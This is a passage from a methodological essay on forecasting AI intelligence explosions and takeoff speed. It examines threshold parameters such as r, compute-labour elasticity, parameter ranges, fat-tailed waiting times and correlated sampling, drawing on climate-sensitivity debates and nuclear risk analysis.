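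The central answer also depends on whose best guesses are used. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues each gave medians for the two inputs that determine m: how quickly AI's research taste improves, and how much better a top researcher's taste is than a typical one's. Lifland raised the first from 2.1 to 2.3 and the second from 3.7 to 4. Halstead chose 2.69 and 4.35, and Kokotajlo chose 3 and about 4. In the December equations, m is proportional to the first input and to the logarithm of the second. If everything else keeps its December value, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the last with Lifland's figures, 8 percent less time with Halstead's and 11 percent less with Kokotajlo's. This rescaling is rough because the August version also changed other parts of the model, but it puts three colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence on different sides of the line between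 slowing and accelerating progress.

The 38 percent is no longer a current forecast, because the November update by Lifland and colleagues has overtaken it.

### Newer estimates

Later research has not put r clearly on one side of the line. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. With Forethought's factor of three on either side of the median, a median of 1.2 would put 58 percent of draws above the line, and a median of 1.9 would put 79 percent above it. Chan and colleagues call the uncertainty substantial and list other possible obstacles, including data shortages and training runs that take months.

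Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reach a central estimate on the other side of the line. They ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or computing power. It could only if each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes new improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster, so that the feedback loop outweighs the growing difficulty of finding them.

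Cunningham and colleagues calculate from existing data that self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the condition is not met. But they think the figure has been rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

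These results are compatible. An r above 1 implies acceleration once AI does all the research, while the 9 percent figure applies to a period when people still did much of it. AI can also make progress faster without making it self-sustaining, just as a one-off doubling of the workforce would. Papers that seem to disagree about acceleration may be describing different stages of automation, so it helps to check which stage each threshold refers to.

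### When the estimates form two clusters

In the cases above, the best guess is at least a value the forecaster finds plausible. It may not be when the evidence falls into two separate groups. If half the estimates of some input are near 0 and half are near 2.5, their average is about 1.25, which none of the evidence supports. The median is no better, since with equal groups it can fall anywhere in the gap.

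One such input in takeoff models is the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power for experiments, which measures how easily one can replace the other in AI research. Above 1, the two are substitutes, so adding many AI researchers can make up for a fixed supply of computing power, because they can design better experiments. Below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing because they are waiting for computing power.

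An elasticity of 1 is itself a threshold. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what an explosion requires on each side of it when computing power is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the familiar condition applies and λ/β must exceed 1. If it is below 1, an explosion happens only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

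The estimate of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers comes from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes.

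Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of this idea. One treats raw computing power as the input and gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. The other assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI systems. Those systems have grown so quickly that the price of such experiments has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

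The average of the two estimates, 1.24, is almost four standard errors below one and more than seven above the other. When Whitfill and Wu simulated errors in their data, the standard errors roughly doubled, but the average was still at least two standard errors from both estimates. Worse, 1.24 is above the threshold, so a central run at the average would treat labour and computing power as substitutes and leave out the bottleneck.

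Suppose a forecaster gives the two versions equal weight and thinks that λ/β has a 60 percent chance of exceeding 1. If the bottleneck version rules out an explosion, the overall chance of one is 30 percent. Running the model at the averaged elasticity instead gives 60 percent.

Both takeoff models in this section use elasticities in the gap. Forethought assumes exactly 1, and the AI Futures Model's median is about 0.87. The AI Futures Model can still produce an explosion because research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, so the bottleneck doesn't limit it. An intermediate value may be right if the truth is a blend of the two versions, but assuming a blend would be a judgement about how research works, and neither of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates supports it.

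The clusters are also less certain than the standard errors suggest. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the estimate built on those experiments could be "badly wrong". The higher estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when they use only data from 2020 onwards. It falls to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing differently.

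In more recent work, Chan and colleagues still call the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it.

### Finding the threshold and counting draws

The first step is to find where the model's behaviour changes. In a small model, algebra gives the switching point, as with r = 1. In a large program, a modeller can run the model at the low and high ends of an important input and see whether successive doublings get shorter or longer. If the direction differs between the two runs, the modeller can try the midpoint and keep halving the interval to locate the switch. The modeller then repeats the search with other inputs at different values, because the switching point may move. In Whitfill and Wu's model, for example, the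 value that λ/β must exceed depends on how well labour substitutes for computing power.

If every plausible combination of inputs falls on the same side of the line, the central run correctly shows whether progress slows or accelerates. This would be true of Forethought's model if r could only be between 1.1 and 1.3. Otherwise, modelers should run the full simulation, label each draw by whether progress slows or accelerates, and report the share of draws on each side.

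Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent threshold is an estimate, like their 9 percent figure, so it may also be uncertain. As an invented example, suppose the true value of the 9 percent figure is log-uniformly distributed between 4.5 and 18 percent. If the threshold is exactly 15 percent, 13 percent of draws exceed it. If the threshold is equally likely to be 10, 15 or 22.5 percent, the share rises to 19 percent. The simulation should therefore draw both numbers each time and compare them.

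When estimates are clustered, the forecaster should make each draw by first picking a cluster at random, weighted by credibility, and then a value from within it. The forecaster should publish the weights, since readers may well disagree with them. Readers who have the result for each cluster can apply their own weights without rerunning the model.

Individual curves are still useful for explaining what might happen, provided there is one for accelerating progress and one for slowing progress. For Forethought's model, these could be a run at r = 1.9, labelled as typical of the 58 percent of draws that accelerate, and a run at r = 0.63, labelled as typical of the 42 percent that slow down.

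## Choosing parameter ranges and deciding how much of the tail to keep

Forethought's estimate of a 58 percent chance of acceleration depends on its choice of 0.4 to 3.6 as the range for r, so parameter ranges need as much scrutiny as equations.

Modellers usually set ranges from a mixture of measurements, surveys and judgement. Epoch AI has measured r for image recognition, with a 90 percent interval that extends a factor of about 1.7 on each side of the central estimate. Forethought used a factor of three, which leaves room for errors in its five adjustments to the measured value.

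Forethought collected several estimates of the initial speed-up. The two answers from its survey of researchers translate into 10 and 28 times for software alone. An estimate based on how much researchers would slow down with less computing power gave 21 times, and a simple economic model gave 15. The *AI 2027* forecasters had calculated 5 times for a weaker AI and 417 times for a stronger one. Forethought deliberately set its median at 8, lower than all of these except the 5, because earlier AI systems may already have made the easy improvements. This choice is reasonable, but it pushes every result in the same direction.

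Estimates of how far software can improve before reaching its limits depend on judgement. Forethought estimated that AI training is 2 to 6 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and that the limits are another 4 to 10 above human learning. It added the low ends and the high ends to get 6 to 16, and used a uniform distribution over that range. If the two parts are independent, this makes the extremes too likely, because the total is near either end only when both parts are. If each part is also uniformly distributed, the total has a 2 percent chance of falling between 6 and 7, compared with 10 percent under Forethought's distribution.

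Modelers also need to state whether the ends of a range are percentiles or absolute limits. Forethought's are absolute limits, so no draw has an r of 3.7, even though Forethought's own estimate was about 4 before the last three adjustments. Forethought warns that its model understates the tails in both directions, because it leaves out the possibility of a radically new approach to AI and of an early end to progress under the present one.

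### What each shape assumes

A uniform distribution gives equal weight to intervals of equal width, so r is as likely to lie between 3 and 3.5 as between 0.5 and 1. A log-uniform distribution gives equal weight to intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio, so r is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. A log-normal distribution is also based on ratios, but it concentrates the weight around the median and has no upper limit. It suits a quantity that is the product of many independent factors.

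The table applies all three to Forethought's range for r. The log-normal version treats 0.4 and 3.6 as the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Shape | Median r | Mean r | Chance that r is above 1 | Chance that r is above 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.0 | 2.0 | 81% | 0% |
| Log-uniform | 1.2 | 1.5 | 58% | 0% |
| Log-normal | 1.2 | 1.5 | 61% | 5% |

Switching from a log-uniform to a uniform distribution raises the chance of acceleration by 23 percentage points with no new evidence. A uniform distribution represents ignorance poorly when an estimate could be several times too high or too low, because it puts most of the probability near the top of the range. It works better for shares between 0 and 1, or for quantities already measured in orders of magnitude, such as Forethought's distance to the ceiling.

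Distributions also differ in how quickly extreme values become unlikely. Conte and Kelly (2021) distinguish fat tails from "heavy" ones such as the log-normal's, which shrink more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law. Other economists count the log-normal as fat-tailed. For forecasting, the important difference is that a log-normal always has a finite mean, while a distribution whose tail shrinks only as fast as 1/t has an infinite one.

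### How an ordinary range gives an infinite mean

No one has to choose a fat-tailed distribution to get a fat tail. In the growth equation for fully automated research, write ε (epsilon) for the exponent λ−β, the excess over the threshold, and g for the growth rate at the start. If ε is above zero, software reaches infinity after a finite time:

time to explosion = 1 / (ε × g)

Suppose g is 1 a year and a forecaster thinks every value of ε from 0 to 0.6 is equally likely. The central run, with ε at 0.3, gives a wait of 3.3 years, which is also the median. But the wait exceeds 10 years whenever ε is below 0.1, which happens in 17 percent of draws. It exceeds 100 years in 1.7 percent and 1,000 years in 0.17 percent. Waits of 100 to 1,000 years are ten times as long as waits of 10 to 100 years and a tenth as likely, so each range adds the same amount to the mean, about 3.8 years. Every further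 tenfold range adds another 3.8 years, so the mean is infinite.

The obvious repair is to discard the smallest values of ε:

| Smallest ε kept | Draws discarded | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7% | 6.9 years | 3.3 years | 14.5 years |
| 0.001 | 0.17% | 10.7 years | 3.3 years | 16.4 years |
| 0.0001 | 0.017% | 14.5 years | 3.3 years | 16.6 years |
| No cut-off | 0% | Infinite | 3.3 years | 16.7 years |

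The cut-off determines the mean, but we can't choose the cut-off from evidence. If β is 1, cut-offs of 0.01 and 0.001 correspond to r values of 1.01 and 1.001, and no measurement of r is nearly precise enough to distinguish them.

The mean also depends on how draws beyond the cut-off are treated. Removing every wait of more than 100 years gives a mean of 6.9 years, but recording each of those waits as 100 years gives 8.5. A simulation with no cut-off hides the problem, because the average of any finite number of draws is finite. That average then depends on the smallest ε drawn.

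Other shapes give very different results, and a forecaster could easily choose among them out of habit. A log-uniform distribution can't start at zero, so the modeller has to pick a lower bound. With a range of 0.01 to 0.6, the mean wait is 24 years and the median 13. With a range of 0.001 to 0.6, the mean is 156 years and the median 41, so even the median depends on the bound. A log-normal distribution with a median of 0.3 and 90 percent of its weight within a factor of three of that median gives a mean of only 4.2 years, because it puts almost no weight near zero.

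Much of the trouble with the tail comes from asking when software becomes infinite. At ε = 0.01 that takes 100 years, but software is already about 38,000 times better after ten. For software to become 1,000 times better, the longest wait in the range is 6.9 years, the mean is 3.3 and the central run gives 2.9. Using a finite milestone therefore removes this tail without a cut-off. Long waits return if ε can be negative, since at −0.6 a 1,000-fold improvement takes more than 100 years.

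### A theorem for the general case

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao et al., October 2026) proved that the infinite mean does not depend on the distribution being uniform. In the paper's model, improvements arrive at random times, and each multiplies the level of software by the same factor. The arrival rate is proportional to the software level raised to the power ε. An explosion is certain if ε is above zero and impossible otherwise.

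The theorem assumes that the forecaster knows the size of each improvement and the current rate of arrival, and that ε is independent of the random arrival times. It also requires the probability density of ε, meaning the probability per unit of ε, to be continuous and above zero at ε = 0. Then, among draws that explode, the following holds for large t:

chance that the wait exceeds t ≈ (density at ε = 0) / (g × chance that ε is positive × t)

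The formula without random arrivals shows the reason most simply. In it, the wait exceeds t only if ε lies between 0 and 1/(g × t). The probability that ε is in such a narrow interval is the interval's width multiplied by the density, so it is proportional to 1/t. In the uniform example, the density is 1/0.6, so the chance of waiting more than ten years is 1.67/10, or 17 percent.

Li and colleagues gave r an illustrative log-normal distribution, matched to a 90 percent interval of 0.73 to 2.09 taken from Chan and colleagues. About 74 percent of the distribution lies above the threshold. Given an explosion, the median wait is 17 months, but 15 percent of waits exceed five years and 7 percent exceed ten. They also fixed r at 1.386, so that only the arrival times varied, and let each improvement double the software. The 95th percentile was then 32 months, and the probability of longer waits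 fell exponentially. Random arrivals alone therefore don't produce the infinite mean, which comes from uncertainty about r.

A log-normal distribution gives an infinite mean here but gave a finite one in the earlier example, because the density at the threshold matters more than the type of distribution. Here the distribution describes r, and the threshold of 1 lies well inside it. In the earlier example it described ε, and the threshold of zero lies at its lower end, where a log-normal has no density. Forethought's log-uniform range for r also includes 1, so its equations would have the same tail if they had no ceiling.

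The theorem applies to an idealised equation. Li and colleagues also show that software never becomes infinite if growth saturates or, in a version of their model with delays, if every improvement takes a fixed time to deploy. Both conditions presumably hold for real software. The result is best used as a warning about forecasts of the "explosion date" and as a way to check how strongly a mean depends on draws near the threshold.

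### The same algebra in climate science

Climate scientists have worked with nearly the same formula for decades. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. With no feedbacks it would be about 1.2°C. But warming adds water vapour to the air, melts ice and changes clouds, and on balance these effects cause more warming. If each degree leads to a further f degrees, the total is 1.2 × (1 + f + f² + …), which adds up to:

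warming = 1.2°C / (1 − f)

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, worked out what this does to a symmetric range for f. They used a normal distribution with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, typical of the climate models of the time. Warming is 3.4°C at the mean, 2.5°C one standard deviation below it, and 5.5°C one above. It is 2.0°C two standard deviations below the mean and 13.3°C two above. The basic result was already familiar, and RealClimate, a website written by climate scientists, traces it to papers from the 1980s.

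Roe and Baker argued that better knowledge of feedbacks would do little to rule out high warming. Their formula supports this for moderately high values. The chance of warming between 4.5 and 8°C is 18 percent if the standard deviation of f is 0.20, 20 percent if it is 0.13 and 18 percent if it is 0.10. But across the same three standard deviations, the chance of more than 8°C falls from 16 to 6 to 2 percent. Hannart and colleagues (2009) objected that, on Roe and Baker's own assumptions, narrowing the range for f narrows the range for warming almost in proportion. They have a good case for the whole range, since halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 shrinks the 90 percent interval for warming from 2.1–8.8°C to 2.6–4.9°C.

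A normal distribution for f has some density at f = 1, so the mean warming is infinite in theory, even after excluding runaway draws with f above 1. In practice, the density there is so low that letting f come ten times closer to 1 adds only about 0.2°C to the mean. In the takeoff example, letting ε come ten times closer to zero adds 3.8 years, which is longer than the whole central run. This calculation is a quick way to check whether an infinite mean is a technicality or a serious problem.

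### The dispute over the dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that fat tails could overturn ordinary cost-benefit analysis of climate policy. He called his central result the "dismal theorem".

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In the standard formula that Weitzman uses, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
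2. The logarithm of future consumption, after climate damage, follows a normal distribution, which has a thin tail. Nobody knows its standard deviation.
3. Economists have to estimate the standard deviation from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the values it might have turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of the size of the disaster.
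4. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially with the size of the disaster, which outweighs the shrinking probability. The expected value is infinite, however many observations there are.
5. To get a finite answer, Weitzman puts a floor under consumption, derived from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe. As the floor approaches zero, the answer grows without limit.

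The floor serves the same purpose as the cut-off on ε. Weitzman considers a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, it should give up 83 percent of consumption to remove the risk. The same formula gives 33 percent if the multiple is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000.

Weitzman's temperature estimates also show how sensitive 1/(1 − f) is as f approaches 1. An average of 22 studies gave a 5 percent chance of at least 7°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and roughly a 1 percent chance of at least 10°C. He then added 0.067 to f to account for greenhouse gases that thawing soils and other natural stores would release, which raised the two temperatures to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. Weitzman called such figures "unbelievably crude", but thought it worse to treat small, uncertain probabilities as exactly zero.

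William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known climate-economy models, replied in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) that the theorem needs two strong assumptions. Harm must become infinite as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough that probability falls more slowly than harm rises. In a simplified version of the model, expected welfare is finite with a risk aversion of 2.5 and a tail exponent of 1.5, but infinite with a risk aversion of 3.5 and a tail exponent of 1. Nordhaus found infinite harm unrealistic because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision.

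Nordhaus also offered a test of how much the tail matters. Suppose a planner decides how far from a fault line people may build, first considering only earthquakes likely to occur once a century, then adding those likely once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. If the best distance soon settles, the planner can stop adding rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, there is no best distance, and Nordhaus calls this "strong tail dominance". In intermediate cases, the answer settles slowly and the tail matters a great deal. Nordhaus looked for strong tail dominance in evidence about past climates and in historical collapses of consumption, and did not find it.

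Robert Pindyck accepted the fat tail but questioned the assumption of unlimited harm. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) compares a thin-tailed exponential distribution of warming with a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. Both give about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is 0.7 percent under the exponential distribution and 4.1 percent under the Pareto. Pindyck assumed that consumption would fall by 91 percent at 10°C, but proposed that the value of an extra unit of consumption stops rising at some temperature. The next table applies his formulas with a risk aversion of 2 and different temperatures for that limit, with the value of an extra unit set to 1 when there is no warming.

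| Value stops rising at | Expected value, thin tail | Expected value, fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

If harm stops rising at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the stronger case for cutting emissions, because it makes warming of 2 to 4°C more likely. If harm stops rising at 10°C, the two distributions give almost equally strong cases, and if it keeps rising beyond that, the fat-tailed one gives a clearly stronger case. Pindyck's bound, like Weitzman's floor, makes the answer finite, but the fat-tailed answer still depends heavily on where the bound lies.

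In the end, Weitzman, Pindyck and Nordhaus disagreed less than the theorem's name suggests. Weitzman had admitted from the start that the floor was arbitrary and that nobody knew how much extra caution the theorem justified. Weitzman (2011) said he was "far more committed" to the basic ideas than to the particular formulation. Pindyck agreed that climate policy should focus much more on extreme outcomes, and knew of no data that could settle whether the tail is fat. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, concluded that tail events need careful analysis but that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

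A tail can matter a great deal even when every mean is finite. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, attributes around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change to outcomes with a probability of 5 percent or less. Estimates of the social cost of carbon that omit these outcomes will be far too low.

Later evidence thinned the temperature tail. As Roe and Baker had expected, the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave much the same range as the 2007 report. But in 2021, after combining evidence from feedbacks, recent warming and ancient climates, the IPCC narrowed its likely range to 2.5–4°C and gave 2–5°C as its very likely range, meaning at least a 90 percent chance. If f is normally distributed and the chance of warming within 2–5°C is exactly 90 percent, the chance of more than 8°C is 0.7 percent, compared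 with 6 percent in Roe and Baker's example.

This weakens Weitzman's temperature estimates but does not affect his theorem. Weitzman had argued that even a firm upper limit on temperature would not limit the damage, because nobody knows how bad extreme warming would be. Encouragingly for takeoff models, evidence can justify a smaller tail, which an arbitrary cut-off cannot do. Evidence that moved r clearly away from 1 would shrink the tail of waiting times in the same way.

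### Ceilings and the fast tail

Very fast draws cause a separate problem when averaging the level of software. In the uniform example, ε is above 0.5 in 17 percent of draws, and all of these reach infinity within two years. The mean level after two years is therefore infinite, and it remains infinite even if small values of ε are discarded.

A ceiling on software makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends largely on the ceiling's upper bound. In Forethought's model, the median ceiling is a hundred billion times the starting level, and the mean ceiling is about 4,300 times higher than the median. Raising the upper bound from 16 to 17 orders of magnitude makes the mean nine times larger. Forethought avoids this problem by reporting results in years of progress, with each year equal to one order of magnitude. The mean and median ceilings are then both 11 years.

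### Setting and testing the bounds

A modeller should give a reason for every bound and state whether it is a percentile or an absolute limit. The reason can be that the bound is Epoch AI's 95th percentile, or that it is a rounded-up guess, as long as the modeller says so. An absolute limit needs the strongest support because it assigns zero probability to everything beyond it, and it needs particular care if it lies near a threshold such as r = 1.

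The most defensible cut-off is often the period for which the model makes sense. Few people would trust a takeoff equation to describe the next thousand years, so a forecaster can stop every run at, say, 30 years. Runs that have not finished by then should stay in the results as "longer than 30 years". They make up 5.6 percent of draws in the uniform example, and reporting that share is more informative than reporting any mean that leaves them out.

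Nordhaus's earthquake test works well for takeoff models. The modeller moves each doubtful bound, or the ceiling, by a factor of ten and compares the results. If the mean barely changes, the bound is harmless. If the mean changes enough to affect the decision, as in the uniform example, the modeller should report quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and the chance of passing a stated date.

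Quantiles need the same test, because they are stable only if they lie well inside the cut-off. In the uniform example, discarding values of ε below 0.01 lowers the 90th percentile only from 16.7 to 14.5 years, but the 99th from 167 to 63 years.

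## Setting the links between parameters

Each draw in a simulation includes a value for every parameter, so the modeller has to choose how the parameters are related as well as a range for each. The usual default is to draw each parameter independently, which assumes that learning the true value of one would not change anyone's estimate of another. This is rarely true of takeoff parameters. If AI turned out to be unexpectedly good at programming, for example, most forecasters would also raise their estimate of how well it chooses experiments.

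### Sums and products

The earlier example of two stages lasting 1, 2 or 10 years treated the stages as independent. If instead one cause, such as a shortage of chips, made both stages always take equally long, the total would be 2, 4 or 20 years.

| Link between the stages | Median | Mean | Chance of more than 10 years | Chance of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 8.67 years | 56% | 11% |
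| Always equal | 4 years | 8.67 years | 33% | 33% |
| One long when the other is short | 11 years | 8.67 years | 67% | 0% |

The link doesn't change the mean, because the mean of a sum always equals the sum of the means. The median falls from 11 years to 4 when the stages are equal, even though the worst case becomes three times as likely.

A weak link between the stages is enough to move this median. The median drops to 4 years if the stages share a cause in more than a quarter of draws and are independent in the rest. A quarter of draws corresponds to a correlation of 0.25, on a scale from −1 (perfectly opposed) to 1 (perfectly linked). The drop is sudden because no total lies between 4 and 11 years. With a smoother distribution, the median would shift gradually.

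When every parameter moves together, the model in effect has one uncertain parameter, so the median rule for a single parameter applies. Five linked stages have a median total of 10 years, the same as the central run, instead of 23. A forecaster who treats a central run as the median for several stages with long upper tails is assuming, often without realising it, that the stages are strongly linked.

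For products, a link changes the mean:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if X and Y tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low.

The Automated Coder formula multiplies a doubling time by the number of doublings needed. Surveys of Anthropic staff are part of the evidence for both inputs, so a forecaster who distrusts them would assume more doublings and a longer time for each. With the three values used earlier for each input, a perfect link of this kind gives waits of 9, 21 and 62 months. The mean is 31 months, compared with 27 when the inputs are independent. The reverse link gives waits of 19, 21 and 31 months, with a mean of 24. The median is 21 months in all three cases.

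### What nuclear risk analysts found

Nuclear engineers ran into this problem in probabilistic risk analysis, which uses the failure probabilities of a reactor's components to estimate how often the reactor would have an accident. In *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), Apostolakis and Kaplan showed that analysts were treating one unknown as if it were several. Analysts estimate the failure rates of similar components from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for every pump of that type.

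Suppose a safety system fails only if two identical valves both fail. Each valve fails with a probability of either 0.001 or 0.009, and the analyst considers the two values equally likely. If the program samples the rate separately for each valve, the average chance that both fail is 0.005 × 0.005, or 25 in a million. But identical valves have the same rate, so the chance that both fail is either 1 or 81 in a million, which averages 41 in a million. The difference of 16 in a million is the covariance term in the formula above. With three valves, the correct average would be almost three times the one from separate sampling.

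Engineers call this the state-of-knowledge correlation. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) uses Apostolakis and Kaplan's data to show how large the effect of ignoring it can be. For two valves in parallel, the mean failure probability comes out 2.7 times too low and the variance 50.6 times too low. The analyst therefore underestimates the risk and, because the standard deviation is about seven times too low, is also far too confident in the estimate.

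The correlation concerns what the analyst knows about the valves, and it exists even if they don't physically affect each other. Engineers model physical causes separately, such as a maintenance error that disables several pumps at once. Drouin and colleagues warn that including one kind of link does not account for the other. Takeoff models need the same distinction. A chip shortage that slows two stages is a physical link, while two parameters estimated from one survey share its errors even if the quantities themselves are unrelated.

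Leaving out a link between parameters can also make analysts discard important scenarios. Reactor models contain so many combinations of failures that analysts drop those below a chosen frequency, such as one in a billion per year. Drouin and colleagues point out that a combination may fall below the cut-off only because the analyst ignored the correlation. Similarly, a forecaster who treats two parameters as independent would put the chance that both are in their worst tenth at 1 percent, and might dismiss a takeoff that depends on it. If the parameters were perfectly linked, the chance would be 10 percent.

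Sharing a failure rate between similar parts often has a modest effect on the estimated risk for a whole reactor. *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), written for EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that it raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10 percent in several sample models. The effect can still be large for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together, and it grows quickly with the uncertainty in the rate. If two parts share a log-normal failure rate whose 95th percentile is three times its median, the mean chance that both fail is 56 percent higher than if their rates were independent. If the 95th percentile is ten times the median, the mean chance is about seven times as high.

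One reason to take links more seriously in takeoff models than in reactor models is that every draw uses all of a takeoff model's parameters. There may be only four or eight of these, several of them uncertain by a factor of three or more. In a reactor, by contrast, most of the many possible accident sequences may not involve linked components.

US regulators now expect analysts to deal with the correlation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares mean risks with its safety guidelines, so a method that understates the mean could make an unsafe change look acceptable. NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, issued in 2018 for plant owners who want to change the basis of their licence, calls for correlated sampling wherever one parameter applies to several parts of the model. An owner may use a mean calculated without the correlation only after showing that the correlation is unimportant to the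 decision, for example by showing that most of the risk comes from scenarios that do not use the same parameter more than once.

In the procedure Drouin and colleagues describe, the analyst groups all failures whose rates come from the same data and assigns one distribution to each group. For each draw, the analyst samples each distribution once and uses that value for every failure in the group. Components of the same type can go in different groups if their rates were estimated from different data.

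### Links in Davidson's model and the AI Futures Model

In Davidson's 2023 model, changing one parameter alone can produce an implausible future. Davidson's best guess was that full automation would need 10^36 computing operations with 2020 algorithms, and that automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times fewer. In a comment on the model, Kokotajlo lowered the requirement for full automation to 3 × 10^29 and cut the gap between the two requirements to a factor of 100, advising anyone who made the first change to reduce the gap as well. Davidson had already argued in the report that a smaller requirement for full automation probably goes with a smaller gap.

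If the requirement is low and the gap stays at 10,000, AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive work at 3 × 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25, and its effective compute was higher because algorithms had improved since 2020. A draw with these two values therefore describes a world in which takeoff had already begun by 2023. With the smaller gap, takeoff begins at 3 × 10^27 operations.

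In the AI Futures Model, draws in which AI arrives early tend to have faster takeoffs, for two reasons. Some parameters make automation more powerful throughout a run, so they bring early milestones forward and also speed up what follows. The modellers also specified a correlation between how quickly AI improves at coding and how quickly it improves at research taste.

The December 2025 results show how strong this tendency was. They include dates for a superhuman coder, an AI that matches what a leading company's coding staff could do if every programmer were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and came in 30 copies. Among draws that reached this milestone in 2027, 35 percent had a research-taste loop strong enough to make each doubling take less than about 0.7 times as long as the last, compared with 17 percent of all draws. Multiplying the overall chance of a 2027 arrival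 by the overall chance of such a strong loop would therefore give only about half the model's probability of both.

Kokotajlo, who helped build the model, doubted that the link ran in the right direction. If AI takes longer to arrive, companies will have far more computing power by then. The first methods to succeed will also probably use it wastefully, which leaves room for rapid improvement. A late arrival could then be followed by an extremely fast takeoff. Kokotajlo was unsure about this and wanted to think about it more.

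Both arguments are plausible, and both could be right. Past data offer little help in weighing them, because no one has observed a takeoff. The direction of the link affects any forecast of when AI will far exceed people, since that date is the arrival date plus the length of takeoff. The possible dates are more spread out if early arrivals have fast takeoffs, and closer together if late arrivals do, because the uncertainties in arrival and takeoff then partly cancel.

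### Independent inputs, linked outputs

Inputs drawn independently can still produce linked results if two calculations use the same input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two conditions for a software intelligence explosion. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink. Each must happen fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of research. The conditions are:

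efficiency growth / research input growth > 1

shrinkage of the human-only share / [(1 − σ) × research input growth] > 1

σ (sigma) measures how easily progress on some research tasks can make up for slow progress on others. The central values of the two ratios are 1.07 and 3.45, so an explosion occurs in the central run.

Tadepalli drew the six inputs independently because they came from unrelated data. But both ratios have growth in research input in the denominator, so a low draw for it raises both. The efficiency ratio exceeded 1 in 56 percent of draws, the other ratio in 85 percent, and both in 49 percent.

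If the two ratios were independent, the joint probability would be 56 percent times 85 percent, or 48 percent, so the shared input adds about one percentage point. Its effect is small because Tadepalli's range for research input growth is narrow, from 0.64 to 1.15 a year, while some other inputs vary much more. The published intervals imply a correlation of only about 0.1 between the logarithms of the two ratios.

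The two separate percentages also limit how much any link could matter. The conditions cannot both hold more often than the less likely one does, so they hold together in at most 56 percent of draws. They hold together in at least 41 percent, because they fail in 44 and 15 percent of draws, and those failures cover at most 59 percent in total. A forecaster can calculate these limits without running anything, and doesn't need to estimate the link if the limits are close enough together for the decision.

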